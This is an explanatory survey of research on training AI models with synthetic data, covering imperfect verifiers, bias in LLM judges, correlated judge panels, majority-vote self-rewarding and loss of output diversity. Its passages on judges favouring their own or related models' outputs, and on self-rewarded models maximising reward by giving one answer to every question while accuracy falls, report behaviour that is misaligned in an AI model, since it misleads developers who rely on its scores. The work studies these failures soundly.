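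A hospital or bank might check synthetic data against its own records, which cover only part of the population. To imitate this, researchers retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using reference images in which the classes were unevenly represented. Two methods that select outputs by their similarity to the reference images ended with FIDs of 115 and 116, worse than the 106 from random selection. Selection helped when the reference images were a representative sample. It also helped with faces even when the reference set was skewed, perhaps because faces share so much structure. Combining information from ten holders of real data, without sharing the images themselves, lowered the CIFAR-10 FID to 71.

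Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, are much more optimistic about imperfect verifiers. They study questions with two possible answers. Let p be the generator's error rate, φ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited synthetic data, a model trained on the accepted answers becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

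p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. The condition p < p* is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which says that the accepted answers contain more right ones than wrong ones. An imperfect verifier can easily meet it. In the example at the start of this section, p* is 0.95 for common questions and 0.91 for rare ones, while the generator's error rates are only 0.1 and 0.4.

The theory of Feng and colleagues predicts full success in the same case where the rare share falls to 0.6%. The two results are compatible because 0.6% of an unlimited dataset is still an unlimited number of rare questions, but the share matters when the training budget is fixed. The theory also treats wrong answers as noise that a majority of right answers can outvote. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of question, wrong answers can be in the majority there while the overall figures look safe.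 Feng and colleagues' simulations with limited data show a milder version of the problem, in which training on about 10,000 samples selected by a weak verifier gave better results than training on more.

Feng and colleagues' main experiment shows why a verifier helps. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 solved examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that characterise a matrix, and a program can check them exactly. With greedy decoding, the model was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But choosing among the 50 by the model's own probabilities gave an accuracy of only 19.2%, so the model could often produce a good answer but not identify it. Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first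 model's ordinary outputs. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked examples was still less accurate than the first model, but using an exact check on the examples nearly doubled accuracy.

In a second test, Feng and colleagues used a Llama-2 model to summarise news articles and compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was hardly better than random choice at selecting them. Selecting by Llama-2's own confidence worked better and produced a model that beat the generator. They attribute this to the selected article-summary pairs, which came from a larger pool of articles than the generator had trained on and favoured articles that were easy to learn from. The improvement therefore came with a change in which articles the model learned from, and the test scores don't show how well the model handles the harder ones.

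*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse even with no real data and no outside verifier. Without this filter, errors in their analysis grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. The result is consistent with the matrix experiment, where the model's own confidence was useless for finding better answers, because preventing collapse only requires that errors do not keep growing from one generation to the next. The model does not have to correct the errors it already has, and a confidence score contains no outside information with which to correct them. A model that is confidently wrong about a rare subject can therefore stay wrong without getting worse. If it is unsure about the subject, a confidence filter would tend to remove its answers,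 including the correct ones.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) shows that a little correct outside information can be enough if it targets the questions a model fails. In each round, the model makes several attempts at every question, and an exact check keeps the correct ones. The failed questions go to an outside source, such as human annotators, and the developer adds all of its answers to the training data without checking them. Only a fraction β of these answers need to be correct. Each round multiplies the share of questions still without a reliable answer by at most 1 − β, so with β at 10%, at most about 1% would be left after 44 rounds. In the limit, the model answers every question correctly, even if most of the outside answers are wrong.

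Here rare questions can't disappear, because any question the model fails gets extra attention. This guarantee depends on three strong assumptions. The check must never reject a correct answer, whereas the verifier in the opening example rejects half of the correct rare ones. The model must be able to learn the answer to every question in the data, however rare. The outside source must keep answering a fraction β of the remaining questions, even as they become harder. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition may fail, but suggest that annotators could keep up by correcting the improved model's near misses.

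They tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives test accuracy after five rounds:

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to random questions | 42.0% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to failed questions | 44.6% |

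One round of training on human-written solutions gave 36.9% accuracy. Most of the improvement over filtering alone came from adding outside answers, and aiming them at the failed questions added a little more. The outside source in these runs was another copy of Gemma 2 2B with a fixed number of attempts. Whenever it solved a problem, Amin and colleagues passed on only its correct solutions, which is a cleaner signal than the theory requires. When half of the outside answers were wrong, accuracy was still 43.8%. On a set of programming problems with only 374 training examples, test results showed no clear difference between filtering alone and the fuller method.

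The analyses reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the filter's accuracy. Amin and colleagues assume that it identifies every correct answer, while Feng and colleagues require only that most of the accepted answers be right. Yi and colleagues allow the filter to err in a consistent direction, and the model eventually learns that error. This last case describes language models used as judges better than it describes exact checks on numerical answers.

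### Selecting within categories

A developer who knows which categories matter can apply the filter to each one separately. Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of each MNIST digit so that the digits easiest to generate would not dominate the data. In the example at the start of this section, the developer could keep all 32 accepted answers to rare questions and a random 288 of the 774 to common ones. That restores the 10% share but discards 486 answers, nearly all of them correct. Alternatively, the generator could attempt about 269 rare questions instead of 100. Either way, the accepted data would be 98.9% correct instead of 99.2%, because accepted answers to rare questions are wrong more often. A developer who judged the dataset by that figure alone would prefer the unbalanced version.

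Guo and colleagues tested four ways of restoring the balance between easy and hard problems. Plain filtering with eight attempts per problem raised average accuracy on three test sets from 31.2% to 41.0%.

- Keeping at most four correct solutions per problem gave 41.8%.
- Repeating solutions until every solved problem appeared equally often gave 42.8%.
- Making extra attempts at a problem for each failure gave 42.5%.
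- Restarting the model from partway through a correct solution gave 42.3%.

All four helped, but by less than two points. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides its attempts even more unevenly, with 2 per problem in the first pass, 10 for each of the harder problems in the second and 100 for each of the hardest in the third.

Extra attempts don't help with problems that the generator never solves, and repeating a solution adds no new way of reaching the answer. The developer must also know the categories in advance and decide what share each should have. Data from actual users would be a better guide to those shares than the model's outputs. A quota also controls only how many answers come from each category. If the verifier rejects correct answers about a small country's law because they cite statutes missing from its training data, answers that cite more familiar law will fill the quota.

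## When the judge shares the generator's errors

A developer who doesn't trust one verifier can add a second. Suppose that each misses 10% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, an answer that gets past the first has only a 10% chance of getting past the second, so together they miss 1%. If both fail on the same answers, they still miss 10% and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation φ between their misses, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always fail together. If each misses a share m,

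P(both miss) = m² + φ m(1 − m)

With m at 10% and φ at 0.4, the two checks together miss 4.6%.

The same reasoning applies to a generator and its judge. If 10% of the generator's answers are wrong, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, about 1.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If half of the generator's errors instead come from misconceptions that the judge shares, and the judge accepts all of these errors and 10% of the others, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 5.8%. More than 90% of those wrong answers come from the shared misconceptions. A developer who had tested the judge on a different model's mistakes might still believe that it misses only 10% of the generator's errors.

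A filter can correct a generator's biases only if it accepts an output less often the more the generator overproduces it. A judge with the same biases tends to accept overproduced outputs more often.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that score a model trained on data from a related generator. Preference leakage is the resulting inflation of the score. They distinguish three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

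- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the students that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have brought in another model's style. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the students' answers to questions from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

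The leakage score compares two judges and their two students. For each student, it measures the percentage by which the related judge's win rate exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, then averages the two results. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50%, and 60% exceeds it by 20%. A student with the same win rate under both judges adds nothing to the score, so real differences in quality largely cancel out.

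For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the bias were the same on both sides, each judge would prefer its own student about 62% of the time. Li and colleagues used this pair to compare the kinds of relatedness:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
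| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, the first Mistral student wrote the training data for a second one. The second student never trained directly on the judge's text, yet the score hardly fell.

The ranking in the table comes from one pair of student models, and other pairs gave quite different results. Leakage was also large between Llama and Gemini (16.4% and 21.9% for the two students), but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased judges, because the score measures how far two judges differ, and any bias they share cancels out along with real quality.

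The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on more subjective tasks such as writing. It also grew with the share of synthetic data in a student's training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

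A judge can learn to favour another model's answers by training on that model's judgements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Mistral-7B to compare answers, using verdicts and explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They tested both versions on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, having been told to make it misleading, incomplete or off-topic. The judge trained on GPT-3.5's output chose the better answer only 26.9% of the time, and the one trained on GPT-4's output did so 18.2% of the time. On MT-Bench, a standard benchmark, the judge trained on GPT-4's output was slightly more accurate, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the more biased judge.

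These experiments used judges to evaluate models, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But if a judge with this kind of bias filtered training text from several generators, it would raise the share that came from models related to it.

### Self-preference and justified preference

A judge model that often picks its own answers may be choosing correctly, because a strong model often writes the better answer. To measure bias, researchers need comparisons in which quality cannot explain the choice.

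Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. This gives a rate ρ. For the baseline, the same model compared equally good answers from two other models, one of which Yang and colleagues had designated as the target. The rate at which it picked the target both times is ρ₀, and

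self-preference = ρ − ρ₀

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a score of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Developers therefore have to measure self-preference for each judge rather than assume it is positive.

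Subtracting the baseline does not fully remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either of two outside answers can be the target, so the baseline mostly reflects how often the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that favours long answers, and writes them, would still pick its own more often than the baseline. The score therefore combines a preference for the model's own text with a preference for features that its text happens to have. The distinction hardly matters for filtering, since either preference would favour the same outputs. A more serious limitation is that two language models decided which answers were equally good. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, they agreed with this method on 79.8% of pairs, in a test that concentrated on close cases.

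### How much a panel adds

If one judge is biased, a developer might ask several judges from different companies and take a majority vote. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Averaging k judges whose errors all have the same variance σ² and pairwise correlation φ gives a variance of

σ² (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

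n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to about 2.2 effective votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would amount to only about 2.6.

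The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. A developer who accepted only unanimous verdicts would therefore still let in many errors shared by all nine models.

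Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. Combining the votes differently, by weighting judges by their accuracy or estimating their error patterns statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap caused by their lack of independence.

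Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the reference is only the most popular human answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It had 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses.

In Kohli's experiments, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other three. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, and the panel outperformed each of its members even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. The two results are compatible because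 correlation limits what a panel can add, but whether the panel beats its best member also depends on how much weaker the other members are. A developer needs some correct labels to identify the best member.

Both sets of figures measure how judges' errors correlate with one another. For filtering, it also matters how the judges' errors correlate with the generator's. Nine judges could often disagree with one another and still all accept the generator's most common mistake.

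### A model's own majority vote as the reward

In the extreme case, the model being trained judges its own outputs. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a version of reinforcement learning that needs no reference answers. The model samples 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The training problems can be the test questions, without their answers.

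This can work surprisingly well. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that in *TTRL* the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. They warn that the model may have seen these problems in its earlier training, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

Training on majority-vote labels can work partly because a majority is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread across many alternatives, the right answer wins the vote and training makes it more frequent. Rewards can also be correct when the label is wrong. As *TR-ICRL* (2026) explains, a wrong answer correctly receives no reward as long as it differs from the wrong label. At the start of training in *TTRL*, only 37% of the majority labels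 were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL*, which uses majority-vote rewards in a related method, reports that 16.6% of labels and 71.7% of rewards were correct on AIME 2024.

High reward accuracy can be misleading, however. Suppose that 3 of 20 solutions agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 16 all give different wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer, so the three solutions that share it are rewarded and the correct one gets nothing. Yet 16 of the 20 rewards, or 80%, are correct, because the other 16 solutions are wrong and also get nothing.

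*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in the vote. The first is that the most common answer in the sample may differ from the one the model would give most often over unlimited attempts. More samples reduce this error. The second is that the model's most common answer may be wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right one 30% of the time, sampling more solutions makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

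He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what repeated training does. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty. If each round reached its optimum, the odds p/(1 − p) would be multiplied by e^(1/β) every time. With β = 1 and a starting probability of 40%, p would go

0.40 → 0.64 → 0.83 → 0.93

Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability p still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and each update raises p. For each problem taken separately, training then makes the initial majority answer the only answer, whether or not it is right. A model that initially gave the right answer 30% of the time but usually gave the same wrong answer would lose its correct solutions.

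Average accuracy can hide such losses. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems in three models. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the models lost 21.6% of problems and learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it already solved most of the time.

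### Why larger training sets can fail

Average accuracy also falls with longer training on larger sets. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, but later accuracy on separate test problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting they tried, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the accuracy of the model's sampled solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. A model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question.

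In 600-step runs by He et al., training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to rising rewards and falling accuracy. In one test they chose 32 problems for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved, so the gain can't have come from learning correct solutions to the 32 problems. They cite earlier work that attributes early gains of this kind to learning the expected output format.

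Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. In a simplified model with N problems and two possible answers, each problem has a score z that says which answer the model favours and how strongly. Part of z is specific to the problem, and part is common to all problems, such as a general liking for one number. Training changes z at a rate proportional to

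(the problem's own pull) / N + λ² × (the average pull of all problems)

where λ measures the strength of the common part. Each pull points towards the answer that currently leads for that problem. If half the problems lean each way, the average is zero. But a small chance imbalance shifts every problem slightly towards the same answer, and while the problems are still undecided, that shift increases the imbalance.

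Each problem settles on its own answer at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the common preference grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. The individual answers therefore settle first when there are few problems, but with many, the common preference has time to take over and the model ends up giving every problem the same answer. The experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this. Each model trained for 600 steps on 32 problems at a time, so a model with only 32 problems saw each one 600 times, while a model with 16,384 saw each about once.

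Ding tested the idea in a small Transformer. Removing the common part prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would fail, because it underestimated how often collapse occurred. It also predicts that models that start out confident are safer, but only in the sense that problems keep their separate answers, which can still be wrong.

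Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods for stabilising this kind of training can delay a collapse, but that they need outside information to correct a consistently wrong consensus. A proof checker or a small number of true labels can supply that information. Sometimes a model can provide a more useful check on its own answers if checking is much easier than answering. He and colleagues trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. When each model judged whether its own solutions reached the target, its judgements became less accurate at around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, but its instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

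## How repeated selection by preference narrows a model

A perfect correctness check leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged, but when people choose between good outputs, their preferences change those proportions. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like best. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains a model on it also trains the model towards those users' taste.

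Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when a developer repeats this kind of selection. In each round, the current model generates K candidates and a person picks one. The chance of picking candidate x is proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like x. With K = 2, this is the formula that developers use to fit reward models. The next model trains only on the picks, and the theory assumes that it learns their distribution exactly.

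When K is large, the candidates are a good sample of everything the model produces, and one round gives

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) e^(r(x)) / Z_t

where Z_t is the average of e^(r(x)) under the current model. As with a repeated filter, each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after t rounds

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(t r(x))

The optimal policy in RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β). After t rounds, repeated selection produces the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t, so five rounds correspond to β = 0.2. Repeated selection does this without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It acts like a KL penalty that weakens every round, whereas in RLHF the developer fixes β and the optimum doesn't change.

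### Two equally good styles

Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, half the time in each, and the reward for one is higher by ln 2, about 0.69. Someone who sees one example of each then picks the higher-reward style two times out of three. When the number of candidates, K, is large, the odds of the model using that style double every round, from 1:1 to 32:1 after five rounds. With fewer candidates the odds grow more slowly, because the candidates are often all in one style, leaving people no choice between the two.

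| Round | Share of preferred style, K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| 2 | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 5 | 86% | 94% | 97% |

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^(r(x)) rises every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^(r(x))) / (maximum of e^(r(x)))

Selection raises the average of e^(r(x)) only if some outputs have a higher reward than others, and repeated selection gradually removes those differences. In the example, let e^(r(x)) be 1 for one style and 2 for the other. With large K, the first round raises the average from 1.5 to 1.67, while the sixth adds only 0.015. In the limit, the average reaches the maximum and the variance is zero.

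In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, if the first model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the process converges to only those outputs, in the proportions that the first model gave them. If people liked a thousand pictures equally and more than all others, the theory predicts that all thousand would survive. In practice, exact ties are rare, and when each round uses a finite sample, chance would gradually eliminate some of the tied pictures.

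The collapse also doesn't mean that individual outputs get worse. If the reward measures quality, the surviving outputs are the best the first model could produce. But if the reward also reflects taste, as in the example, the model loses a style that was just as good.

### Selecting images of planes

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers used simulated choices to select 2,500 of them for retraining. In one experiment, the reward was five times the probability that a separate classifier assigned to the class "plane". Over ten rounds, the model collapsed to generating planes.

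This is a strong preference. A picture that the classifier is certain shows a plane gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one it is certain shows no plane. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect but gives little indication of how quickly milder human preferences would produce it.

A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, its highest probability for any class. This reward did not target any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became more unequal as training went on. Three independent runs gave similar results. Precision, which measures how many of the generated images resemble real ones, rose while FID got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the worse FID mostly to the class imbalance, which a developer looking at images one at a time would have missed. Yi and colleagues avoided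 this imbalance in their digit experiment by selecting within each digit, and Ferbach and colleagues kept the classes roughly balanced by adding real images in every round.

### Changing preferences and competing ones

Users may come to like what they see most often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards the model's average output after each round. A fixed reward determines which outputs survive, but when preferences drift, any output can become the only survivor, depending on the starting point. In a CIFAR-10 experiment without real data, the model generated 10,000 images a round and trained on 5,000 of them. When simulated users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, the model moved towards cats instead.

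Wei and colleagues describe this as amplifying even slight advantages. However, their convergence proof covers only cases where the model and its users already lean heavily towards one output, and the experiment started with users who cared about a single class. It remains unclear how often a slight initial lean would decide the outcome.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies selection by two parties who may want different things. A model's owner selects training data, and the public then selects which outputs to share. Variety disappears fastest if both have the same favourites. If they share only some favourites, only those outputs survive.

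Both results follow from the large-K formula, since a full cycle multiplies each probability by e^(r(x)) once for the owner's reward and once for the public's. When the two sides have no favourite in common, Falahati and colleagues conclude that the owner, who selects first, decides which outputs survive and the public only chooses among them. The formula does not support this if the next model learns from both selections, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. The surviving outputs would then be those with the highest sum of the two rewards. Their language-model experiment, which used GPT-2 and rewarded only response length, is too simple to settle the question.

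### Loss of variety in language models

Preference training makes language models' outputs less varied, but so do other parts of their training. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B that learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Semantic diversity, a measure of how much outputs differ in meaning, was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning alone and between 0.21 and 0.41 with the five preference methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, gave 0.24. Six other versions adapted to news through pseudo-labelling, in which a model writes the training examples. Four of them scored only 0.07 or 0.08, including the one without any preference training.

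In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, to continue poems at successive stages of its training. The diversity of its continuations was 45.4% after pre-training, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO, the preference-training stage, which nearly halved what was left.

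Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks with 16 answers to each prompt. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
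|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, so there was little left for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and further training on text from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of what had returned. The reinforcement learning in all three versions used automatic checks or other rewards rather than repeated human choices, so the table is not a direct test of Ferbach and colleagues' theory. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept most of its variety, but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think.

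Researchers disagree about how supervised fine-tuning affects diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all of a model's answers had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the data, which would explain the disagreement. A model becomes narrow if it imitates two narrow generators but may not if it imitates many writers.

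*The Price of Format* (2025) reports that the fixed prompt templates used for chat limit how much variety a higher temperature can add to a model's outputs.

### The preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why preference training should narrow a model even when many answers are equally good. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Annotators with this habit would give higher ratings to the kind of answer that a language model already considers likely. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

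r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p₀(x)

where r_true(x) is the answer's real usefulness, p₀(x) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the RLHF formula gives

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true(x)/β)

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters, and it works like a lower sampling temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

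Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. For 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, they checked whether the more probable answer received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. These values can't be used directly in the formula above, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and depend on the rating scale. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity or relevance, so part of the measured preference could reflect real differences in quality.

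If the remainder is a true bias, repeated selection will strengthen it. When K is large and the answers are equally useful, t rounds raise the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + αt, provided people's idea of what is typical stays fixed. If that idea follows the latest model, as in Wei and colleagues' work, the power becomes (1 + α)^t. For α = 0.1, twenty rounds give powers of 3 and 6.7, respectively.

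A narrowed model may still be able to produce the missing answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses at once, with a probability for each, instead of one. With this prompt, the diversity of Tulu's poems stayed at about 30% after every training stage. Much of the variety had therefore survived training but become harder to sample.

The choice of prompt also affected models trained on the outputs. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions with different prompts. They had another model solve the questions, then trained three small Qwen models on the solved questions. The Qwen models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions from the ordinary prompt and rose to 37.5% with the best version of the new prompt. Asking for a list of questions gave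 34.3%. The new prompts may have changed the questions' difficulty as well as their variety, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

### Telling removed errors from removed answers

Developers often want narrowing. A base model's outputs vary partly because many are wrong or incoherent, and losing those is an improvement. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measure diversity only among valid outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and counted two programs as the same if they always returned the same results.

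By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at the valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced a higher share of repeats than the supervised fine-tuned ones. Both results can hold if the preference-tuned models produce more valid programs. For example, if each model writes 32 programs, one might produce 8 that run and all behave differently, while another produces 28 that run but show only 14 different behaviours. The second model produces more distinct working programs, although half of its working programs are repeats.

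Shypula and colleagues found a similar overall gain for short stories, but GPT-4.1-mini rated both the stories' quality and their similarity, so the result depends on that model's preferences.

If training removed only errors, it would raise the probability of every valid answer to a given prompt by the same factor. A developer can test for this by sampling the model before and after training, discarding the invalid outputs, and comparing the variety of the rest. The average difference between pairs of valid outputs is a better measure of variety than the number of distinct outputs, which can rise simply because the trained model usually produces more valid outputs.

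Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the lost diversity that remained when they compared only correct answers was:

- 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as formatting rules
- 57% to 64% on mathematics
- 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems
- under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety consisted of errors, while on IFEval most of it consisted of valid answers. The comparison is imperfect because measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two of them. A weak base model often has fewer than two on hard questions, so its figure comes from easier ones. The result also depends on how difference is measured. Think's correct solutions appeared more alike when compared by program structure than by text.

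A model that has lost valid answers gains less from repeated sampling. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

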